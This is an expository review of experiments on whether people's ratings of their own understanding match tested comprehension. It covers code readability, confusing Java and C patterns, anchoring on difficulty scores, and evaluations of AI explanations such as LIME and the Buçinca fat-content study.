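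Later experiments also cast doubt on the idea that ratings fall because people discover specific gaps in their knowledge. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked people online to rate their understanding of six things, explain one, and then rate all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

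| Experiment | The thing they explained | The five things they didn't explain | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | no control group |
| 2 (328 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People who had tried to explain how a zip works also became less sure that they understood helicopters. Meyers and colleagues suggest that failing to explain one thing makes people feel ignorant more generally. Ratings fell even in the control groups, so part of the drop comes from rating the same things twice.

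If readers rate their understanding of a program lower after trying to explain it, they may have discovered that they misunderstood something, or they may just feel less sure of themselves. Comparing the two ratings can't show which was right, so a comprehension test is needed.

### Explanations of an AI's decisions

Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who had seen explanations of an AI system's decisions. Participants played private lenders on a website where an AI predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The AI was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, but never the trees themselves. Red shading marked details that raised the predicted risk, and blue shading marked details that lowered it. In one request, having three or more dependants lowered the predicted risk by 7 percentage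 points.

The researchers ran the study twice, with 40 people whom a moderator supervised by video call and with 107 people who worked alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's predictions only | not included | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the AI decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
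| Predicted the AI's output for new cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the supervised group, where they fell by 0.65. Chromik and colleagues had expected this group to think more carefully, and its members spent about 11 minutes on the explanation, compared with 7 minutes online. The drop is more than three times as large as those in Meyers and colleagues' control groups, so rating twice probably doesn't explain all of it.

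Ratings fell only when participants saw how many predictions they had got wrong. Taking the test didn't lower them in either group. A wrong prediction feels the same as a right one until the reader sees the answer. The reader of the driving program could predict several times that the car will return to the right lane and remain just as sure, but would discover the mistake by watching the car stay in the left lane.

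Supervised participants averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and online participants 2.66, compared with about 1.9 for random guessing. Participants rated their understanding at 4 to 5, but someone could deserve a 4 and still do badly on most of these questions. The researchers had told participants that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of each kind of information about a borrower. Six of the eight questions asked them to place the predicted risk within a range of 20 percentage points, which requires knowing how much each detail matters.

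The results also apply only partly to readable programs, because these participants had to infer general rules from examples, while someone reading an if-else program can see the rules.

### Ease of reading and familiar patterns

People can't observe their own comprehension directly, so they infer it from signs such as how easily they read something and how familiar it seems. These signs are useful but unreliable. For ordinary prose, judged and tested comprehension typically correlate at about 0.25, so differences in readers' judgements account for only about 6% of the variation in their scores. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes a similar problem in people who learn from online videos. They can follow what they see happening and wrongly assume they also understand the underlying mechanism.

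The driving program is easy to read because its lines are short and use everyday words. But ease of reading depends on the lines that are there, and the reader's mistake is about a missing line, so nothing in the text interrupts the reader where the misunderstanding occurs.

The reader then fills the gap with their knowledge of how people drive. Every line is consistent with the belief that the car returns to the right lane, so a reader who rereads the program to confirm that belief will succeed. The affirmation bias in judgements of formal rules may arise in a similar way.

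Programmers also interpret individual symbols using meanings they learned elsewhere. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (Langhout and Aniche, 2021) describes a 2019 discussion about whether a compiler, the software that translates code for a computer to run, should warn about expressions such as `2^16`. In mathematics, this often means 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536. In most programming languages, `^` instead compares the binary digits of two numbers, and the result is 18. Similarly, `10^9` gives 3 instead of a billion. Developers who joined the discussion found examples of this pattern in published code. The people who wrote that code probably didn't feel unsure, because the expression has an obvious but incorrect meaning.

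### When students recognise confusing code

Langhout and Aniche tested whether students misread "atoms of confusion" and whether they find them confusing. Gopstein and colleagues had introduced the term for the smallest pieces of code that people tend to misinterpret, and had found that these patterns caused readers of C code to make errors. Langhout and Aniche adapted 14 of the patterns to Java and recruited 132 computer science students at Delft University of Technology.

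Each student first wrote down what seven short programs would print. Some programs contained a confusing pattern, and others did the same thing in a plainer way. The student then saw five new pairs of programs, each with a confusing and a plain version side by side. For each pair, they chose the more confusing version or answered "both" or "neither".

Overall, the two measures agreed. *Investigating the Perception and Effects of Misunderstandings in Java Code* (Langhout, 2020), a thesis on the same experiment, gives results for each pattern. Students made mistakes on 37% of the programs with confusing patterns and 13% of the plain ones. In the comparisons, they chose the version with the pattern as more confusing 54% of the time and the plain version 11%.

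Seven of the 14 patterns significantly increased errors. The paper describes mistakes as 2.7 to 56 times more likely with these patterns, but those figures are odds ratios. The lowest corresponds to a rise in the error rate from 27% to 50%, and the highest to a rise from 0% to 52%.

The agreement is much weaker when it comes to which patterns cause trouble. The table shows seven examples, with simplified variable names.

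| Pattern | Example | Wrong answers with the pattern | Wrong answers with the plain version | Chose the pattern as more confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing braces | `if (a) f(); g();` | 41% | 13% | 93% |
| Increase within an assignment | `a = b++;` | 55% | 9% | 66% |
| Missing indentation, no braces | lines of a loop all start at the margin | 52% | 0% | 57% |
| Type conversion | `a = (int) 1.99f;` | 57% | 5% | 29% |
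| Octal number | `a = 013;` | 80% | 45% | 28% |
| Arithmetic used as logic | `(a - 3) * (b - 4) != 0` | 14% | 0% | 71% |
| Misleading indentation, with braces | lines start in the wrong place | 6% | 0% | 73% |

Missing braces are the clearest case in which people's sense of clarity agrees with their performance. In the example, `f()` runs only if `a` is true, but `g()` always runs. Students often got this wrong, and nearly all of them recognised that braces would have made the code clearer.

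Type conversion and octal numbers caused many errors but seemed less confusing. Java converts 1.99 to the whole number 1 by dropping the fraction, but a reader might expect it to round up to 2. Java reads `013` in base eight because it starts with a zero, so its value is eleven. Students answered one of the octal tasks quickly and mostly incorrectly, which Langhout interprets as a sign that they jumped to the wrong conclusion. The number's familiar look may have made them feel that they understood it.

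Most students found the version with the pattern more confusing for four of the seven patterns that significantly increased errors, and for four of the seven that didn't. Across all 14, there is almost no correlation between how much a pattern increased errors and how often students chose the version with it as more confusing. These figures are rough because each is based on only about 20 to 40 answers. A larger experiment might also find that some of the patterns without a significant effect do cause errors.

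An earlier study by Gopstein and colleagues helps explain why people notice some problems and not others. They watched 14 developers work through confusing code while thinking aloud. Some developers didn't know what a piece of code meant, so they had an obvious reason to feel confused. Others had no such obvious reason, because they wrongly believed they knew what the code meant or weren't paying enough attention.

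Seeing the two versions side by side may also have hidden some confusion. The plain version of the type conversion explicitly rounds down, which shows what the shorter version does. A student who sees both may find the shorter one clear, although it would have misled them on its own.

### Code that looks worse than it is

Students disliked arithmetic used as logic but usually read it correctly. The example in the table checks that `a` is not 3 and `b` is not 4. If `a` is 5 and `b` is 4, the calculation is 2 × 0 = 0, so the condition is false. This is an odd way to write the check, but a reader only has to subtract and multiply. Students complained that it took much longer to see what the code was for, so their ratings may have accurately reflected the effort required, even though few of them made mistakes.

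Layout had a similar effect. Most students found badly indented code more confusing whether or not it had braces, but many misread it only when the braces were missing. Readers tend to rely on indentation to see which lines belong together unless braces already show them. The code with braces and the code without them came from different programs, so this wasn't a controlled test of braces, but it suggests that layout can affect how clear code feels more than how well people understand it.

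Langhout and Aniche describe another experiment, in which dos Santos and Gerosa showed people pairs of programs that did or did not follow 11 recommended coding practices. Seven practices made code seem more readable, one made it seem less readable, and the other three had no significant effect. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the practices helped anyone predict what the code would do.

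Familiarity can make experienced programmers and beginners disagree about the same code. Java has a compact form of if-else, in which `x ? a : b` means "a if x is true, otherwise b". On a popular programming forum, users had voted it the best way to convert a true-or-false value into a number, and commenters called it the most readable. At Delft, 61% of students found it more confusing than ordinary if-else. Yet 23 of the 29 answers about programs that used it were right, and some of the students who answered correctly wrote that they weren't sure how it worked. This is close to underclaiming, although they doubted their understanding of one language feature, not the whole program. Unfamiliarity may also partly explain why people in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment rated the if-else version of a driving policy hardest to use.

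The driving program would look much harder in this form:

```
action = !carNear ? KEEP : leftFree ? LEFT : SLOW;
```

Someone who hasn't seen the notation before might say they don't understand it. But once they learn that `!` means "not", they can correctly predict what the car does on an open road. No car is near, so the first condition is true, the action is KEEP, and the car stays in the left lane. The strange notation might help by making them follow the symbols instead of relying on what they know about driving, but none of these experiments tested that.

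*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) describes a survey in which most programmers recognised certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite code that already worked.

### Being told how hard the code is

People's ratings also depend on information unrelated to how they read the code. People who see a number before estimating something tend to give estimates that are too close to that number, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this the anchoring effect.

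In an experiment reported in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2021), Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues showed 43 students an invented difficulty score beside each of three Java methods. The scale ran from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). One group saw a 4 beside every method and the other saw an 8, but both groups saw the same code.

For each method, students received five inputs and wrote down what the method would return and what its documentation said it should return. They then rated its difficulty on the same scale from 0 to 10. Students who had seen a 4 gave an average rating of 5.1, while those who had seen an 8 gave 6.9. This difference of 1.29 standard deviations is very large, and it is especially striking because students had already worked through each method when they rated it.

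Tested comprehension did not move. The researchers combined accuracy and speed into one score:

```
score = (correct answers / 30) × (1 − time taken / longest time taken by anyone)
```

Both groups averaged 0.37, but with only 43 students, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. A combined score can also hide changes in accuracy and speed that cancel out. A student who gets 24 of 30 answers right in half the longest time scores 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. A student who gets all 30 right but takes 60% of the longest time scores 1 × 0.4, which is also 0.4.

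Suppose a researcher told one reader that the driving program scores 2 out of 10 for difficulty and told another that it scores 8. The first reader would probably rate it as easier. If the hint affected comprehension no more than it did in this experiment, both readers would be equally likely to predict that the car returns to the right lane.

In a larger experiment, Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin (2022), in *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions*, moved the hint to the instructions, which participants read before seeing any code. They recruited 206 students and 50 professionals, including six researchers. Some participants read that an expert system had rated the code 3 out of 10 for difficulty, some read that it had rated it 8, and a control group received no rating. Each person then saw either an easier or a harder Java method and rated its difficulty from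 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for students and professionals together:

| Hint | Easier method | Harder method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 10 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| None | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 8 out of 10 | 3.1 | 6.4 |

The hint had a significant effect overall, but the code itself had a larger one. For the harder method, the average ratings follow the order expected from anchoring. For the easier method, people who had read that the code was hard gave lower ratings than people who had received no hint, which anchoring can't explain. Wyrich and colleagues found no significant difference in the hint's effect between the two methods, but the evidence for anchoring is clearer for the harder one.

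Students and professionals did not differ significantly in how much the hint affected their ratings. Participants in this experiment rated the code but didn't answer questions about it, so the evidence that a hint can change ratings without changing comprehension comes only from the 43 students.

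## When does a comprehension test mislead?

A comprehension test misleads when people can pass it without the understanding researchers are interested in, or fail it despite having it. Programmers have reached right answers through false beliefs about a language, and found faults by remembering code instead of reasoning about it. People have also predicted a model's output well but overlooked its mistakes. Others have given wrong answers because of a slip or something the question wasn't meant to test. Luck adds to these problems when a test is short, but a longer test with the same kinds of questions wouldn't remove the other problems.

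### What right and wrong answers conceal

An answer alone doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, the think-aloud study mentioned earlier. Fourteen participants (five master's students and nine professionals) each worked out what eight short C programs would print, and later went over their answers with the interviewer. Most of the programs contained a pattern that had confused people in an earlier experiment.

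Of the 112 answers, 17 were wrong. The pattern under test was the only cause of ten of these errors. In the other seven, something else was partly or wholly responsible. For example, one program tested whether people know that C evaluates "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`):

```
if (0 && 1 || 2)
```

Two students got this program wrong because they misunderstood conditions in C, which treats every number except zero as true. One thought that 2 couldn't count as true, and the other seemed to think that a condition must contain a variable. A researcher who saw only their answers would have wrongly recorded two mistakes about the order of evaluation.

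Meanwhile, a professional who did misunderstand the order got the program right. He thought that "and" and "or" had equal priority and that C worked through them from left to right. For this condition, his rule happens to give the correct result. It would have failed if the same operators had come in a different order:

| Condition | His rule | C's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 or 2 | (0 and 1) or 2, which is true | (0 and 1) or 2, which is true |
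| 2 or 1 and 0 | (2 or 1) and 0, which is false | 2 or (1 and 0), which is true |

The same man got all eight programs right. One of them contained the condition `10 % 3`, which gives the remainder when 10 is divided by 3. He knew that 3 doesn't go into 10 exactly, so the remainder wasn't zero and the condition was true. But when the interviewer asked for the remainder itself, he counted on his fingers and still wasn't sure.

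Two mistakes can also cancel out. A student didn't know how C groups the parts of `V2 = V1 == 3 ? 2 : 4`, which uses the compact form of if-else, but he grouped them correctly because he wrongly believed that `==` could appear only in a condition.

Gopstein and colleagues conclude that experiments that score only the output may underestimate misunderstanding. Their results suggest that this didn't happen often. Among 95 right answers, they identified only three cases where the person had a gap or false belief. The true number may be higher, because people don't voice every assumption. But the wrong answers were often a poor guide to what people had misunderstood, since seven of the 17 had a cause the researchers hadn't intended to test.

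One of those seven errors probably involved no misunderstanding. A developer with 39 years of programming experience correctly worked out that `V1` was 2 and `V2` was 1, then gave the values in the wrong order. The researchers suggest that he may have written down the numbers from the variables' names instead of their values.

A wrong answer can also hide more than one gap in knowledge. One student thought that C would ignore the zero in `013`, which marks the number as base eight. The same notation also misled students reading Java. After the interviewer explained it, the student still made a mistake converting the number, calculating 1 + 8 = 9 instead of 8 + 3 = 11.

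Even someone with no false beliefs can predict a program's output without knowing what the program is for. Here is the driving program with its words replaced by letters:

```
if A:
    if B:
        X
    else:
        Y
else:
    Z
```

Anyone who can read if-else and knows that A is false can predict Z without knowing that the program drives a car. The programs in the think-aloud study were similar, because the researchers had named the variables `V1`, `V2` and so on to avoid giving away what the code did. Right answers therefore showed that people could follow the language, but not that they could work out a program's purpose.

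A test's instructions can also give people clues. The researchers told everyone that each program "compiles and runs without error", and several participants used this to rule out interpretations. One student suspected that a program wouldn't work, but changed his mind when he remembered the instructions. Programmers rarely have such a guarantee when they read unfamiliar code.

### Remembering code instead of reasoning about it

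People can find a fault in their own program by remembering that a line used to be different, without working out what the line does. When Oertel and colleagues asked participants how they had spotted each fault, participants attributed an average of 59.3% of the faults they found in self-written code to remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in AI-assisted code.

This difference is large enough to explain why people found more faults in their own code. Multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown:

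| | Self-written code | AI-assisted code |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% |
| Found by remembering | about 52% | about 27% |
| Found in other ways | about 36% | about 53% |
| Share found of the faults people didn't remember | about 76% | about 72% |

When people couldn't rely on memory, they did almost equally well with both kinds of code. This calculation is only suggestive, because the faults people remembered may also have been easier to find by reasoning. People may also be wrong about how they noticed a fault.

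Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall rather than comprehension, but argue that this doesn't invalidate their results because developers draw on both when they work on code. That argument is reasonable for a developer who returns to a program on the same day, as these participants effectively did, but less convincing for one who returns a year later and has forgotten the details.

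Removing the program before asking questions stops people from working through it line by line, but it makes memory matter more. People lose marks on details they understood and then forgot, and gain marks on details they remember but never understood.

In early work, Shneiderman found that people who recalled a program better were also better at modifying it, which supports using recall as a sign of comprehension. The connection may be weaker for AI-written code. People can understand a program by reviewing it carefully, without typing any of it, so they may remember less of its exact wording.

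### How the choice of questions changes the result

The quiz in *(Im)Paired Programming*, which compared students who built a web game with a coding agent or a restricted chatbot, was mostly closed-book. Students couldn't see their programs, apart from short extracts in some of the questions. There were three questions of each of four types:

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
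| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two extracts is from your code? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group scored significantly lower on every type of question except the last. But the largest difference was on the questions that asked students to recognise their own code. Both extracts in each of these questions did the same thing, so understanding what they did didn't help students choose between them. Students who had written the code themselves had an obvious advantage, and the agent group did little better than guessing.

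These recognition questions account for just over half of the difference in overall scores, and the two recall types together account for about two-thirds. On the questions about purpose and changes, the agent group averaged about 69% and the chatbot group about 81%. The agent group therefore probably understood less, but the difference was smaller than the overall scores of 67% and 84% suggest.

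Agent users were about as good as chatbot users at predicting the effect of a change, but worse at identifying what the code was for, even though both kinds of question used the same pieces of code. The researchers suggest that the questions about changes may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. Neither group scored close to full marks, which counts against the first explanation. However, each student answered only three questions about changes, so the true difference on them could plausibly be as large as 18 percentage points in the chatbot group's favour.

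General knowledge may have helped both groups. In one question, participants saw JavaScript code that looked for a part of the page labelled `status`, and had to predict what would happen if the label on the page became `game-status`. The game's status message would stop updating. Anyone who knows how JavaScript finds parts of a page could work this out without having seen the game.

The researchers checked whether people could guess the answers to the recall questions. An AI model had written the wrong options, so differences in style might have revealed the right ones. Two students answered 12 sample questions without seeing the programs they came from and got 38% right, while guessing would be expected to get 50%. This suggests the options contained no obvious clues. But if each student answered all 12, the result is 9 out of 24, which is compatible with a true success rate of almost 60%.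 The check also didn't cover the questions about purpose and changes, where general knowledge was more likely to help.

The two groups did about equally well at extending their games. The researchers estimated that better starting code raised agent users' scores on this task by about 18 percentage points, and that weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. The second estimate assumes that understanding the code caused students to do better. The researchers adjusted for scores on an initial web programming quiz, but other differences in skill could still have affected both results.

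A researcher who had used only the extension task might have concluded that the agent didn't affect understanding. The task is realistic, because developers have to extend the code they have, but its scores depend on both people's understanding of a program and the program's quality. Giving everyone the same program to extend would separate the two, but the point of the experiment was to have students work on their own code.

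### When a test is too easy

In the experiment by White and colleagues, students' average quiz scores were almost identical with and without AI to explain the code. These averages don't prove that AI made no difference, because students got every question right on 50% of the tasks with AI and 58% of those without. Many scores were so close to the maximum that real differences couldn't show, a problem called a ceiling effect.

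The quiz had four questions, so a student who understood the code just well enough to answer them would get the same score as one who could have answered ten. If AI had raised a student's understanding from the first level to the second, the quiz would have shown no improvement. It could also have missed some harm, if AI had weakened a strong student's understanding but left enough to answer all four questions. White and colleagues therefore say that they found no evidence of a benefit, not that AI has none.

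Harder questions would leave more room for scores to differ, but they can make people seem to understand less than they do. For example, someone with a low score in the capture-the-flag experiment on formal rules might still be able to judge whether a single sequence of events satisfies a rule.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

People can be good at predicting what a model will do and still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using a linear regression that estimated the prices of New York apartments. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results, so each extra bathroom, for example, added $350,000 to the estimate.

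The researchers recruited 1,250 people online. About a fifth saw no model. The others saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same estimate, so that only the presentation differed. For each of 12 apartments, people first guessed the model's estimate, then saw it and gave their own.

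The first guess is a test of simulatability, and the table shows the average error on the ten ordinary apartments.

| Model | Average error in predicting its estimate |
|---|---|
| Two features, visible formula | $132,000 |
| Two features, hidden formula | $206,000 |
| Eight features, hidden formula | $239,000 |
| Eight features, visible formula | $261,000 |

People predicted the simple, visible model best. Seeing the formula didn't help with eight features, perhaps because there was too much to take in.

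The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, but they stayed closer to the model's inflated estimate than people who couldn't see it. They also made larger errors on the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms and a known sale price. People who had seen no model estimated that price more accurately than those who had.

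The result appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, but not in a third, in which people gave their own estimate before seeing the model. In a fourth, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left out the prediction step and warned some participants that the apartments were unusual. A visible formula again made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, but only if they hadn't been warned. The researchers think the extra detail distracted people from the apartments' odd features.

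If so, these people had not necessarily misunderstood the model. The prediction test may have correctly measured how well they could simulate it, but catching a mistake also requires noticing that something about the case is unusual. Similarly, someone could correctly predict that the driving program will keep the car in the left lane on an open road without noticing that traffic there is supposed to keep right.

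### Short and artificial programs

Test scores also depend on which programs researchers choose. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, suggest that this helps explain why experiments often reach conflicting conclusions. They give the example of comments, the notes programmers write in code to explain it. Börstler and colleagues tested comprehension by asking people to fill in missing lines, and found that comments made code seem more readable but did not improve comprehension. Sampaio and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same kind of test and found the opposite.

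Controlling an experiment carefully can make its programs less realistic. Nielebock and colleagues wanted to compare the effects of comments and meaningful names without giving one group more information than the other, so they gave one group code with comments but obscure names, and the other group code with meaningful names but no comments. Developers don't usually write code either way, so the results may not apply to code that has both.

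Many experiments also use very short programs, some with no more than 12 lines. Chin and Holmes analysed 604,000 methods from 49 large software projects and found that longer methods tended to score as more complex and harder to read on standard measures. An experiment that uses only short code can't show how length affects comprehension. If the programs vary in length, researchers may attribute an effect of length to complexity.

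The measures also varied widely among methods of similar length. Experiments typically show each person only a few programs (no more than 16 in those that Chin and Holmes reviewed), so two experiments could disagree just because they used different examples. Participants are often students who have never seen the project the code comes from, so their scores may understate how well its developers would understand the same code.

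Because developers had written and reviewed the code in these projects, Chin and Holmes assumed that someone could understand it. They didn't test anyone's comprehension. Their data show how artificial test programs can differ from ordinary code, but not whether using more realistic programs would make experimental results agree.

### What ratings can add

Asking people how sure they are can reveal a weakness that a right answer conceals. In the think-aloud study, one student gave the right answer for a program that used a string, but said he was "really shaky when it comes to strings in C". But asking doesn't reveal mistaken beliefs that people don't doubt. The same student was sure, wrongly, that `==` could appear only in a condition.

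Ratings and comments can also cover parts of a program that a short quiz leaves out. One student in *(Im)Paired Programming* wrote that the agent's comments showed where to add new features, but that everything was much harder to understand without having fully reviewed the code. Another complained that agents could change unexpected parts of a program. These are plausible reasons for students to doubt their understanding even after doing well on 12 questions, but nobody tested whether their doubts corresponded to real gaps.

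Two of the research teams used people's ratings of their own understanding to support their tests. Balepur and colleagues were reassured that students' ratings matched the results of the AI-generated quiz, and Oertel and colleagues made a similar argument about their fault-finding task. This agreement is some evidence that both measures reflect understanding, but memory could also produce it. People who remember their code well may feel that they understand it and also find faults in it faster.

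There is less evidence that ratings capture effort. Chin and Holmes cite three studies in which code with more possible paths through it required more mental effort but did not lower comprehension. A test can therefore miss extra effort, but ratings may miss it too. In White and colleagues' experiment, slower reactions suggested that students were working harder with AI, but neither their quiz scores nor their ratings of workload and difficulty changed significantly.

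Ratings can also measure whether people say they would use a program, which a comprehension quiz doesn't. In the experiments on Neverlang, students' intention to use the tool was related to how useful and easy they found it, but only weakly to their test scores. But what people say doesn't always match what they do. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple, visible model said they were slightly more confident in its estimates than people who saw the hidden model with eight features, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely. In the second experiment, confidence didn't differ significantly either.

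## What goes wrong when explanations are evaluated by only one of the measures?

Researchers who use only one measure can choose an explanation that people like but can't use, or reject one that would have helped them. They can also fail to notice that an explanation makes people perform worse. Two experiments from 2020 show that conclusions about explanations of AI decisions can depend on the measure used. Research on learned logic programs used comprehension tests instead of ratings and found that even a correct explanation can harm comprehension. Some recent work uses language models in place of people, so it measures neither what people feel nor what they can predict.

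### Ratings and gains in prediction

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five ways of explaining a neural network's decisions. One network judged whether a film review was positive, and another judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were:

- LIME, which lists the most important features of a case and gives each a weight;
- Anchor, which gives a rule that makes the same decision very likely whenever it applies;
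- Prototype, which shows the most similar case the network knows;
- Decision Boundary, which shows step by step how to edit the case until the decision flips;
- Composite, which combines the other four.

The researchers recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the network's decisions before and after seeing explanations, and the change in accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. The network was wrong in half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer. The students also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?"

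The table shows the average ratings and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Explanation | Reviews: rating | Reviews: change | Incomes: rating | Incomes: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.8 | +1.0 | 5.4 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | 3.9 | +1.7 | 5.0 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | 4.5 | +3.7 | 4.2 | +1.7 |
| Decision Boundary | 3.9 | −1.9 | 4.6 | +5.3 |
| Composite | 4.5 | +3.8 | 5.1 | +0.3 |

For incomes, a designer who relied on ratings would have rightly chosen LIME first, since it had both the highest rating and the only significant gain. But the second choice would have been Composite, which hardly improved predictions. For reviews, the same designer would have adopted LIME without good evidence that it helped.

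The experiment was too small to rank the methods reliably. Each change has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 percentage points. Even LIME's gain for incomes could be due to chance. If no explanation had any effect, ten comparisons would still produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly. For reviews, moving from a rating of 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An effect at the upper end of that range would be useful, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled one out. Across the five methods, average ratings and gains correlate at about 0.5 for both networks, but five methods are far too few to establish a relationship.

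A more recent study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), also gives reason to doubt ratings. It varied how correct explanations were and asked people to predict a model's output and rate the explanations on five statements. The ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). When the explanations were less correct, ratings fell somewhat, but prediction accuracy fell more sharply. A designer who saw only the ratings would have underestimated how much errors in the explanations hurt people's predictions.

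The five ratings agreed strongly with each other, which suggests that they measured something consistently. Random error in the ratings is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak correlation, though error in the prediction scores could still be part of the reason.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students' ratings matched their quiz scores more closely than in these two studies. But those students were rating their own understanding of a program they had just built, whereas people in the two studies were rating the quality of an explanation.

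### Predicting an AI and making decisions with it

A prediction test can also lead to choosing the wrong explanation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared two explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. One showed photographs of four meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The AI misjudged a quarter of the meals.

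In one experiment, 183 people saw each meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. The researchers call this a proxy task, because it stands in for the task the AI is meant to help with. In another experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 received the AI's recommendation with an explanation, and the rest received a recommendation alone or no help. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

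| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| **Making decisions** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

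A designer who used only the prediction test would have judged the two explanations equally good. A designer who went only by people's preferences during the decision task would have chosen the ingredient explanation, and people would then have followed more of the AI's mistakes. Asking people whether they understood how the AI made its recommendations wouldn't have helped either, because their ratings did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

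Even overall accuracy on the real task would not have revealed the problem, since it did not differ significantly between the explanations because the AI was right most of the time. Taken at face value, the figures in the table imply that similar meals produce better decisions overall only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in six. However, the three-point advantage for ingredients when the AI was right could easily be due to chance.

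Buçinca and colleagues suggest that preferences reversed because the tasks demanded different amounts of thought. People predicting the AI's decisions had to study its explanations, and most said the ingredient explanations required more thinking. People making their own decisions could skip that work and accept the AI's recommendation. They may also have thought that an AI with a more demanding explanation was more competent.

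The researchers didn't test this hypothesis directly, but a third experiment gives it some support. They asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions, which probably made the participants pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. So even a test on the real task can give misleading preferences if the researcher's method changes how carefully people think.

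The two main experiments also had different participants, and only those in the prediction task were told the true fat content. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both with almost the same design and got the same main results.

The experiment on apartment prices showed that people can predict a model's output well without catching its mistakes. Here, two explanations were equally useful for prediction, but people were better at catching mistakes with one than with the other. In the 2025 experiment by Silva and colleagues, software that followed only people's preferences also led them to accept more bad advice, so the problem isn't limited to this older study.

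Ratings can even favour an explanation that hides a serious fault. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones. Choosing the explanation that produced the most trust would have helped to get a biased model accepted.

### Learned programs that have to teach people

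In 1988, the machine-learning researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for judging a system that learns from examples:

- Weak: its predictions improve as it gets more data.
- Strong: it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules.
- Ultra-strong: it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who only studied the examples.

A system can satisfy the strong criterion without anyone understanding its rules. The ultra-strong criterion can only be checked by testing people.

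Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, turned this idea into an experiment. They worked with inductive logic programming, in which a system uses examples and background facts to learn a logic program. Here is a short logic program, in which `:-` means "if" and a comma between conditions means "and":

```
q(A,C) :- r(A,B), r(B,C).
r(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
r(A,B) :- father(A,B).
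```

The last two lines make `r` mean "parent", so the first line makes `q` mean "grandparent". Muggleton and colleagues defined a program's comprehensibility for a group of people as the average accuracy with which they can use it to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The learning system passes the ultra-strong test if:

```
accuracy after studying the learned program
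    > accuracy after studying only the examples
```

This definition makes comprehensibility depend on the readers as well as the program. It doesn't ask readers for their opinion at all.

To test the criterion, the researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a rule about chemical reactions, so that students couldn't use what they knew about families. They recruited 43 students who knew Prolog, the language of the program. One group of 22 tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After reading the program that the system had learned, they averaged 5.24. A second group, who saw the program without first trying to find the rule, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different.

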